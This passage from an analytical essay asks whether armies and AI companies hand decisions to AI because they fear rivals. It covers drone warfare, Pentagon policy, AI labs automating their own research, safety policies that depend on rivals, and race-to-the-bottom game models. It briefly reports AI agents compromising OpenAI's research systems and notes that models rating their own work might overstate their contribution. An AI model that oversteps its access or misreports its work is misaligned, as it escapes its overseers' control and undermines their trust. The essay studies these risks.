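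Many Chinese specialists also doubted that their own forces were ready. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick's review of dozens of Chinese journal articles on AI and warfare, describes their worries about a shortage of good military data, networks that an enemy could disrupt, inadequate testing, and systems whose reasoning commanders couldn't follow or trust. Scharre shares several of these worries. Kania thought China's tradition of centralised command could lead its leaders either to refuse to give up control to machines or to prefer a machine to officers with no experience of war.

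Chinese journal articles show what specialists discuss, which may differ from what commanders believe. An author who wants research money has a reason to describe the Americans as far ahead, just as US Air Force officers had a reason to predict hundreds of Soviet missiles. Believing that the United States has better AI is also different from believing that American officers have handed decisions to it. These articles are fairly good evidence that China watches American adoption of AI, but much weaker evidence that suspected American delegation has led China to delegate.

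Hegseth's memo has since given them more to worry about. Suppose a Chinese planner thinks there is a 30% chance that the United States will let AI select targets without approval. The planner reckons that a government with such plans would publish a memo like Hegseth's nine times in ten, and one without them five times in ten, because American officials often talk this way to impress their own bureaucracy. After reading it, the planner should raise the probability to

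(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.44.

That would be enough to change the planner's choice in the stag hunt described for Alder, where the threshold was one third. The memo could have this effect even if Hegseth only wanted to speed up slow offices. But a planner who knew American politics well enough to expect such language from any administration would learn almost nothing from it.

### What machines decide in combat

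The war in Ukraine is better evidence of what armed forces have delegated. Drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS. Software commonly helps them navigate and recognise targets, but in a typical mission a pilot still flies each drone and a commander decides whether to attack.

There are exceptions. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut in 2024 in which ten drones that found their own targets killed at least two soldiers. In July 2026 a Russian drone with experimental AI killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station and had no link to it during the flight. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. The operators had chosen only the type of target in advance, so by the definition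 used for insurers they had delegated the decision about what exactly to hit.

It is less clear how far Russia has gone. CSIS states that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself, and that Russia has come closest with a drone called the V2U. Later, to support its argument that the United States must start experimenting with autonomy, the same study describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The two statements might be compatible if one uses a stricter definition of autonomy, but an American official who read only the second would get a much more alarming picture of Russia.

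The war also gives armies a reason to delegate that doesn't depend on whether they think the enemy is delegating. Most drones depend on a radio link to their operators, and both sides jam these links. Suppose a piloted drone hits its target 60% of the time if the link holds and never if it fails, while a drone that finds its own target hits 30% of the time in either case. The autonomous drone is better once the enemy jams more than half of all flights. An army that switches for this reason is responding to jamming, which its soldiers can observe every day.

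In one fairly clear case of copying an enemy, Russia is imitating Ukraine's Delta software, which combines reports from drones, satellites and soldiers into a shared picture of the battlefield and helps units coordinate their drones. Russian military theorists repeatedly named Delta as a Ukrainian advantage, and CSIS reports that Moscow has urgently begun to build an equivalent called Svod. The Russians were acting on good information, because they had seen Delta used against them. Svod, like Delta, mainly helps people make decisions.

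US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll also praised Delta to senators for connecting drones, sensors and weapons in one network, and contrasted it with the fragmented American systems. Ukraine is no threat to the United States, so this looks like learning from another country rather than reacting to a rival. At least some of the American interest in military AI would exist even if no one feared that an enemy would get Ukraine's technology.

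American forces may have delegated more to AI in their offices than in their drones. NOTUS cites reports that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds. The figure doesn't show that anyone skipped a check, because many officers could have worked at the same time and people may have chosen much of the list before the war. But when a system proposes targets at that rate, an investigator would want to know how long officers spent on each one and how often they rejected one. Early in the war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that its records listed as a military site, reportedly because the data were out of date. An officer who approved the strike from the same records could not have noticed the mistake.

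### Would people delegate because a rival has?

*Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016) reports two survey experiments by Michael Horowitz that tested whether a rival's behaviour changes what Americans think of autonomous weapons. Earlier polls had found broad opposition, but their questions gave no context. In the experiments, people became significantly more supportive of developing autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were developing them. They also became much more supportive of using them if this would protect American troops.

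The first result supports one step in the argument, that a belief about rivals can lead people to support building a weapon. But the public doesn't decide how a missile battery works, and someone can favour developing a weapon while wanting an officer to approve every shot. The second result suggests that people may accept delegation for more immediate reasons than a rival's plans.

Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg later studied national security experts, who are closer to the real decisions. *Algorithms and Influence* (2022) examined how AI affects choices during a crisis, and found that experts responded more harshly to a rival's accident if a machine had caused it than if a person had. The experts may have blamed the rival for choosing to rely on the machine. In Lin-Greenberg's earlier wargames, which involved a different kind of incident, players escalated less when they lost a drone than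 when they lost an aircraft with a crew. Using machines may therefore reduce escalation when one is lost but increase it when one causes an accident.

A government that expects harsher treatment for a machine's mistakes has a reason to delegate less. The finding also suggests how a spiral could start by accident. Suppose one side's automated patrol boat rams a rival's ship because of a software fault. The rival retaliates, and the first side, which knows that nobody ordered the collision, takes the retaliation as proof of hostility. This is a misunderstanding in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's sense, because each side is wrong about what the other thinks happened.

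None of these experiments tested whether the people who would make this decision in practice delegate more to AI when they think a rival has done so. In a direct test, researchers would tell randomly chosen officers that a rival's system fires without human approval, then see whether they remove the approval requirement from their own system. Another group would need to be told that the rival has better software but still requires approval. Without that group, researchers could mistake fear of the rival's technology for fear of its delegation.

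### Is there a military AI race at all?

Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that the great powers were not in an AI arms race. Scholars usually reserve that term for rivals whose military spending or forces grow unusually fast, and AI accounted for under 1% of American defence spending at the time. But Scharre warned that competition could tempt governments to skimp on testing.

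The argument that spending is too small to matter looks weaker in 2026. In late 2025 the Pentagon set up a group to buy and develop autonomous weapons, with a budget of $225 million. For the 2027 fiscal year it requested roughly $54 billion for the group, 240 times as much, according to CSIS. The request is not yet an appropriation, and part of the increase could come from bringing existing drone programmes under one heading. An American budget also can't show that at least two sides are responding to each other, which an arms race requires.

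Spending is a poor guide to delegation because 10,000 drones are expensive even if each has a pilot, and removing the approval step from a working system may cost nothing. Scharre's warning about testing is more relevant, and Hegseth's treatment of testing as a possible blocker gives it some support.

Scharre wrote in March 2026 that bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military cultures that resist change, rather than ethics and policy, were still holding back AI in the Pentagon. If fear of rivals were a strong influence, we might expect it to have overcome these ordinary obstacles. Hegseth evidently agreed about the bureaucracy, since much of the January memo consists of ways around it, but orders to move faster don't show that the people who receive them are doing so.

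Commanders can also lose trust in a machine quickly. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. People were in the loop both times, but because of the automation they did not properly understand what the system was doing. After the second incident, the military effectively took the Patriot out of use for the rest of the invasion. That decision had nothing to do with the enemy's technology. A force that delegates too early can therefore end up with less automation than one that waits.

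The United States has practical reasons for creating its newest organisation for autonomous weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone efforts together. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the officials in charge want it to be operating by October 2027. They describe its mission as building affordable unmanned forces and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying targets worth more than the weapons used against them. Vincent reports that the officials are concerned about slow adoption, but does not name any rival whose progress set the timetable. Cheap drones would be attractive against any enemy, even one that did not use AI.

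Domestic politics is also part of the explanation. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the company refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon insisted on any lawful use and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Scharre notes that officials presented access to the best AI as necessary to stay ahead of competitors. But they were also fighting over whether a supplier may limit what the government does, a dispute that could have arisen without foreign rivals. In the January memo, Hegseth put the demand for "any lawful use" in the same passage as an attack on diversity programmes and "social ideology".

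Rivals could still matter more in nuclear policy, the part of military policy that governments publish least about. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a nuclear state is less likely to use AI in dangerous ways if it is confident that it could retaliate after a first strike. In the earlier model's terms, such a state loses little by being slower than its rival. A state that fears losing its weapons in the first half hour would lose far more by being slower, as the Soviet leaders who built Perimeter believed they would. Horowitz acknowledges that the evidence on nuclear forces is still too thin to test this. If the argument is right, though, the weaker side faces the strongest pressure to delegate, and researchers who look for that pressure in the strategy papers of the country that considers itself ahead will probably miss it.

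## Do AI companies hand their own research to AI because rivals may be doing so?

Delegating targeting to AI may help an army shoot faster, but delegating research to AI may give an AI company a better AI system, to which it can then delegate more research. If AI systems eventually designed their own successors without human help, researchers would call this recursive self-improvement. No company has got that far, but Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, already use AI for much of the work of building AI.

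### Why research is a special case

A company loses more by waiting to delegate research to AI if that research also improves the AI. Suppose two laboratories each make a month's progress every month, until one delegates research to AI and becomes 50% faster. It is six months ahead after a year and twelve months ahead after two. If its improving systems also raise its speed by 5% every month, its lead is about 12 months' worth of progress after one year and 43 after two. With this feedback, the earlier model's *d*, the loss from being the only one that hasn't delegated, keeps growing while a company waits.

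Bottlenecks could keep the lead much smaller. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as Claude writes more code. Computing power also limits how many experiments a company can run.

Mistakes may compound too. Anthropic warns that flaws in today's models could grow more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors, until people lose control. A faulty claims system at Alder, by contrast, would not design its own replacement. Feedback can therefore increase the harm from both delegating early and being left behind, and a company could reasonably fear either.

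AI companies also see less of what their rivals are doing than insurers do. Birch's managers can time Alder's payments, but an AI company can use an unreleased model in its own research for months before customers notice a difference. Anthropic describes training runs as "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

### What the companies have disclosed

AI companies publish some figures about their internal use of AI. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *S-1*, the document an American company submits before selling shares to the public. The filing reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. A month before the filing, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

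Two other documents, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), compare the time worked by AI agents and by people. Google DeepMind appears to have published no comparable figure for its own research.

| | What the company measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, May 2026** | Share of code merged into its codebase that Claude wrote | Over 80% |
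| **Anthropic, August 2026** | Share of AI research and development that Claude led | 26% |
| **Anthropic, August 2026** | Hours worked by interactive agents per employee hour | 6 |
| **OpenAI, August 2026** | Agent workdays per human workday in its research organisation | 3.1 |
| **Anthropic, September 2026** | Share of code contributions that Claude wrote | Over 90% |

The shares of code mostly measure adoption, because an engineer can decide what a program should do and review it line by line without typing any of it. They are also hard to compare over time. The May figure covers only code merged for production, and Anthropic's leaders were already putting the share at 90% or more when they included scripts and experimental code.

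The 26% figure comes closer to measuring delegation, but it depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which might overstate their own contribution. But a constant bias couldn't explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact level.

At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning makes up very little of what its agents write. The company believes it has built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

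Formal authority over research therefore remains with people at both companies, but it is harder to judge who has real authority. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that reading everything their agents produce would take even non-technical employees half of their working week. Some employees respond by building tools to monitor the agents. If those tools miss something, the agents may have made a decision that nobody knew was needed.

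Anthropic also has some evidence on whether handing more research judgment to AI would be premature. It picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude was about to go off course, and asked various models what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

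If three in ten research decisions are of the first kind, the model would have the better idea about a third of the time (0.3 × 0.64 + 0.7 × 0.2 ≈ 0.33), so a company that always followed it would usually do worse than one that trusted its researchers. These figures are from April 2026. The best model's score on the first kind of decision had risen from 51% in November to 64%, and newer models have probably improved on that. With the systems changing this quickly, a company may gain a lot by waiting a few months before delegating these decisions.

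### What would a competitor make of these figures?

A competitor mainly wants to know how much AI speeds up the research, and the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of that. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time in a research project, and AI does 90% of it instantly. The project then takes 73% as long as before, which makes it about 1.4 times as fast. If writing code takes 60% of the time, the project is about 2.2 times as fast. Two competitors who read the same figure in the S-1 could therefore fear very different speedups.

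Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 people on Anthropic's research teams was that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would without AI, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

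Estimates also differ on how much individual productivity speeds up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that employees would need a boost roughly ten times larger than the one it observed for overall progress to double. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough. A competitor who believed the employees' estimate would therefore conclude that Anthropic was close to doubling its speed if they used Redwood's conversion, but far from it if they used Anthropic's.

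Access to confidential material doesn't remove the uncertainty. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the outside evaluator METR saw such material and found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks competitors could copy how it uses AI in research. The redactions are direct evidence that rivalry affects what the company discloses, but not that it affects what the company delegates to AI.

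News reports also add errors. A summary in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) states that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's codebase in September, but the codebase would include everything people had written in earlier years. Engineers at OpenAI would probably notice the mistake, but a minister or investor pressuring OpenAI might not.

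### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Several companies have said in writing that a competitor's conduct could change their own precautions. In April 2025, OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safeguards against severe harm. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer builds or releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI itself must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

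Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, the company might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was "on track to imminently pass", a dangerous level of capability without equivalent measures. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. In 2026 it went further and dropped a pledge to hold back powerful models, explaining that it would no longer hold them back if rivals were about to match them. Under Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in 2025, the company's use of its own protocols may also depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

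These conditions differ greatly in how far they let a company act on suspicion. In the stag hunt, Alder's threshold for delegating was a one-third chance that Birch had done so. A duty to confirm raises that threshold to near certainty, if the company takes the duty seriously. A clause about what a rival is *about* to do can't require the same proof, because the event hasn't happened. Anthropic would have to act on a forecast, which can be very wrong, as American forecasts of Soviet missiles were.

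The clauses concern safeguards on powerful models, and only indirectly who does the research. OpenAI's framework treats AI self-improvement as a dangerous capability, so a rival's automated research programme could in principle trigger the clause. But if the rival never released the model, it is hard to see how OpenAI would confirm that the programme lacked safeguards.

### The dispute of November 2026

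In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how much people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems (AI far more capable than people). Their argument resembles the one for self-driving cars, that once a machine is demonstrably safer, insisting on a human driver leads to avoidable deaths.

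Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that it was extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, and that only some of them welcomed it.

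An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often spoken up for human control. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) quotes Amodei as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and as arguing that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

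Amodei opposes letting AI govern but thinks letting it write software from start to finish is clearly desirable in many cases, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). He also said it might make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself. This is hard to reconcile with his 2024 prediction that AI systems would one day lead research projects and order humans around, unless he has changed his mind or expects the limits to be temporary.

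Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him. The accusation is somewhat plausible when applied to research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and its figures look much like Anthropic's. But OpenAI intends that researcher to work under human supervision, so Altman's position isn't contradictory.

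People on both sides argued about whether AI would make better decisions and whether people have a right to make their own, but they rarely mentioned fear of a rival. The exception was weapons. Amodei had told CBS in February that weapons might eventually have to be fully autonomous if adversaries deployed such weapons first. He was saying that one rival's delegation to AI could justify another's, but he apparently hasn't said the same about research.

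### What the law requires companies to reveal

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is the closest thing to a rule that companies disclose their internal use of AI. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of those internal risks. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the law doesn't require a company to reveal how much of its research is led by AI. The European Union's AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the market, so its requirements for models used only internally are less clear.

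Companies learn about a competitor's automated AI research mostly from what it chooses to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes public evidence on such research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases". In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), the policy researcher Helen Toner suggests regularly assessing the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every quarter, instead of relying on checks before release. OpenAI wants the law to require it and others to publicly track how close they are to recursive self-improvement.

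### Fear of rivals, or a good investment?

Companies openly admit to competitive pressure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the independent commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that automating AI research is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. The filing is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies selling shares have to warn investors about almost everything that could go wrong.

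Amodei also argued in a September 2026 essay that recursive self-improvement had begun across the industry, including at rival companies, and that this was a reason for everyone to slow down, according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026). According to the same summary, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development.

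The clearest link between rivals and the pace of delegation is a conditional promise from Anthropic, which expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It also expects that the figures it published in September would change if companies coordinated. A company that preferred to slow down as long as its rivals did (a stag-hunt preference) would make this promise, but so would one that intended to race regardless, because the promise doesn't commit the company to anything until somebody builds a way to verify a pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives who feel unable to slow down safely on their own, while Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that the companies are continuing at full speed.

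None of this shows that a company delegated more research because it believed a rival had. A simpler explanation is that delegation saves labor, which a company would want even without competitors. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of 1,000. The supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years. In an AI safety experiment, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between a weak result and the best possible one in about a week. Claude agents closed 97% of it for roughly $18,000, although the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

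The timing also favours this explanation. The amount of code per Anthropic engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. Both increases coincided with changes in what Anthropic's own models could do. If news about competitors had been driving delegation, we might expect jumps after their announcements. Quarterly figures are too coarse to rule that out, and rivalry may well explain why Anthropic hurried to build more capable models.

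*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that everyone serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate AI research. If every company already assumes this, a rumour that one of them has delegated more would hardly change anyone's estimate of what rivals are doing. Suspicion can speed up delegation only if a company is still unsure about its rivals.

Beliefs about rivals are more likely to affect how much a company checks AI's work. Writing code with AI saves money whatever competitors do, but reviewing that code takes time from people who are in short supply, and a company that thinks its rivals have stopped reviewing may be tempted to stop too. In the best-documented case, however, OpenAI slowed work on its best model after an accident, even with competitors close behind. In July 2026 it discovered that AI agents had compromised its research systems, and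 it paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. When it restricted work on its Astra model further in August, the computing power assigned to that model in the training it tracked fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers moved most of the freed capacity to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

Internal documents could show whether a company has ever cut a review short because it feared a rival. Litigation has already made public an old Anthropic slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", but the slide is about what the company hoped to build. An investigator would need a record such as the minutes of a meeting where managers discussed a competitor's use of AI and then decided how many people should check Claude's work.

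## Does knowing more about a rival slow the race or speed it up?

When companies and armed forces hurry because of wrong beliefs about each other, publishing the truth can slow them down, but it can also speed them up if the truth is alarming. Alder's managers might learn that Birch is so close to automating its claims that a few weeks could decide which insurer is first. Whether openness slows a race depends on what the rivals learn, how far apart they are and how much a small lead is worth.

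### When ignorance is safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *x*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest performance wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that hurts every team equally.

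A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Here *e* is enmity, or how much worse it is to lose than to win. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues calculated the chance of disaster under different assumptions about what the teams know. Their formulas give the following results for two teams with an enmity of 0.8.

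| | *µ* = 1 | *µ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody knows any team's capability** | 38% | 0% |
| **Each team knows only its own** | 63% | 27% |
| **Both teams know both** | 59% | 35% |

A team may not know even its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this situation at the time, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

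Armstrong and colleagues concluded that more information increases the danger. The table supports this for teams that start with no information. But companies that have raced for years have some idea of their own strength, so the last two rows are the more useful comparison, and there more information can raise or lower the danger. As Armstrong and colleagues noted, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and *µ* are both low.

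A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if that capability is low. The more capable team always wins, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the winner is reckless if the teams are close in capability. The chance that both teams are in the bottom tenth of the range is 1%, while the chance that they are within a tenth of the range of each other is 19%. Secrecy is therefore safer when *µ* is high. When *µ* is low, even the stronger team is usually weak enough to cut corners, so secrecy gives little protection.

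### How much safety a lead can buy

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same elements to study states racing for a dangerous military technology. They add decisiveness, which measures how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the best performer always wins, so decisiveness is at its maximum.

In such a race, if capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on how tempted the other side is to overtake. Suppose the leader is ahead by a capability gap of Δ and chooses safety *s*. The laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if

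*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* > Δ / *e*.

In both papers, the leader can set its safety as high as the gap divided by enmity, up to 1, without giving the laggard a reason to overtake it. With an enmity of 0.8 and a gap of 0.4, that limit is 0.5. To win, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to 0.1, for a payoff of 0.1, the same as it gets by losing (0.2 × 0.5). If the leader tried for 0.6, the laggard could win with safety of 0.2 and get 0.2, instead of the 0.12 it would get by losing.

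If the gap is only 0.08, the leader can keep safety at only 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%, compared with 50% at a gap of 0.4. A leader that thinks the gap is 0.08 when it is really 0.4 is therefore far more reckless than it needs to be, and accurate information would help. But a leader that believes the gap is 0.4 would become more reckless if it learned that the gap was 0.08.

### How much a small lead matters

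Real races also depend on luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues give a team that leads in performance by *k* a chance of winning of

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *k*)),

where *m* is decisiveness. If *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss whatever the teams do.

Suppose two equally capable teams both choose a safety level of 0.5, with enmity again at 0.8. Each expects a payoff of 0.30. If one team cut its safety level to 0.4, it would be ahead by 0.1.

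| Decisiveness | Chance of winning after the cut | Expected payoff after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 55% | 0.26 |
| **6** | 65% | 0.29 |
| **20** | 88% | 0.36 |

The cut pays only when decisiveness is 20. In the other cases, the extra chance of winning isn't worth the extra chance of disaster.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information except when decisiveness is high. When it is high, rivals that know they are close are dangerous because a tiny cut in safety can win the race. That temptation fades quickly as luck plays a larger part. With public information, rivals may also discover that they are far apart and compete less, whereas with private information, weak teams keep cutting safety because they don't know how strong their rivals are. In one of the paper's simulations, with *µ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer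 once decisiveness falls below about 6.

Nobody can measure the decisiveness of a real race precisely, but it may change as research matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much an extra month of work would help. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain, and the United States was spending far more. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer that decisiveness had risen. They also warn that hype about rapid, certain progress could make states take needless risks. Openness might therefore slow a race in its early years but speed it up near the end.

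The historical examples fit the theory, though they were chosen to illustrate it. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, President Eisenhower gave the delayed American satellite programme priority, and the United States launched a satellite within four months. Argentina and Brazil could have built nuclear weapons but didn't join a race in which everyone knew they were far behind. Both countries also had other reasons to hold back, including the threat of international retaliation and the civilian nuclear technology that the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers.

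News that a technology is possible can also speed up a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause work on superintelligence or continue it with a 15% risk of catastrophe. In the model, states near parity are the most tempted to race, and moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built makes a pause rational in more circumstances. A successful demonstration would remove some of that uncertainty, even if it didn't show which state was ahead.

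### When a laggard gambles

A side that is far behind doesn't always hold back. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard holds off on deploying unless it catches up. If the rivals are highly hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard gambles on the risky technology. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up.

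The table illustrates why, using made-up numbers and an enmity of 0.5. A state that is behind has a 10% chance of winning and no risk of disaster if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 40% chance of winning, a 40% chance of losing safely and a 20% chance of causing a disaster. A less capable state that is behind has only a 20% chance of winning if it deploys now, with a 60% chance of losing safely and the same 20% chance of causing a disaster. A state that is level with its rival has a 50% chance of winning if it waits. Deploying now could raise that to 60%, with a 20% chance of disaster.

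| | Payoff from waiting | Payoff from deploying now |
|---|---|---|
| **Behind but capable** | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| **Behind and less capable** | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| **Level with its rival** | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Only the capable laggard gambles, because it would probably lose the race anyway. If enmity were 0.3, it would wait too.

This complicates the hopeful half of Emery-Xu and colleagues' result. News of a gap calms a hostile laggard only if the laggard concludes that even a gamble would fail. If it concludes only that patience will fail, the race becomes more dangerous. An insurer is in this second position if it learns that it is a year behind but could close the gap by dropping its review tomorrow.

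Stafford and colleagues also found that making the riskiest technologies safer can partly or wholly backfire if nobody is yet using them, because rivals become more willing to deploy them. Sharing a partial fix could have the same effect. If Birch told Alder how to halve its system's errors, Alder might drop a review it would otherwise have kept, and its customers could face more errors than before.

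### Why a weaker side may prefer doubt

Some states deliberately leave their rivals guessing. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) recounts that Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but refused to remove all doubt in public because he thought that would encourage his enemies to attack.

In one model, a strong country considers attacking a weak one that may have armed itself. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the strong country is a dove, which doesn't want to attack, a 10% chance that it is a hawk, which attacks in any case, and a 50% chance that it is an opportunist, which attacks only if it thinks the weak country is unarmed. If inspectors reveal everything, an unarmed country faces a 60% chance of attack and an armed one only 10%, so the weak country has a strong reason to arm. Without inspections, the strong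 country can't base its decision on whether the weak one is armed, so secretly acquiring weapons does nothing to prevent an attack. The weak country may therefore stay unarmed and rely on the strong country's doubt about whether it has weapons.

Baliga and Sjöström found that ambiguity about whether a weak country is armed can leave even the strong country better off, because it faces fewer weapons. But if weapons are so expensive that the weak country wouldn't buy them even under full inspection, the strong country gains nothing from ambiguity. Doubt can also lead an opportunist to attack a country that turns out to be armed.

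Birch might have a similar reason for silence. Suppose it is short of money and still has staff review every claim. If Alder's managers knew how much Birch was spending on these reviewers, they might cut prices to drive it out of the market, so Birch would want to automate before anyone found out about the spending. As long as Alder's managers think Birch may already have automated, a price war looks less promising to them, and Birch can keep its reviewers.

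In the stag hunt, though, doubt makes Alder more likely to delegate, because Alder delegates only out of fear that Birch has. By staying silent, Birch protects itself from a predatory competitor but pushes a frightened one to delegate, and it may not know which kind Alder is.

### Revealing delegation

In these race models, rivals either know or don't know each other's capability. But Alder could know exactly how good Birch's system is and still not know whether a person approves the system's decisions, so the effect of revealing delegation has to be worked out separately. We can start from the stag hunt example, where Alder delegates if it thinks the chance that Birch has delegated is more than one third. Suppose Alder's estimate is accurate and Birch has already made its choice.

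| Chance that Birch has delegated | If Alder can't find out | If Alder finds out |
|---|---|---|
| **25%** | Alder never delegates | Alder delegates 25% of the time |
| **40%** | Alder always delegates | Alder delegates 40% of the time |

So disclosure makes Alder less likely to delegate if it already suspects its rival, but can make it more likely to delegate if it doesn't. Disclosure reduces delegation more when Alder overestimates the chance that its rival has delegated. If Alder puts that chance at 40% when only 5% of insurers have delegated, disclosure would lead Alder to delegate 5% of the time instead of always.

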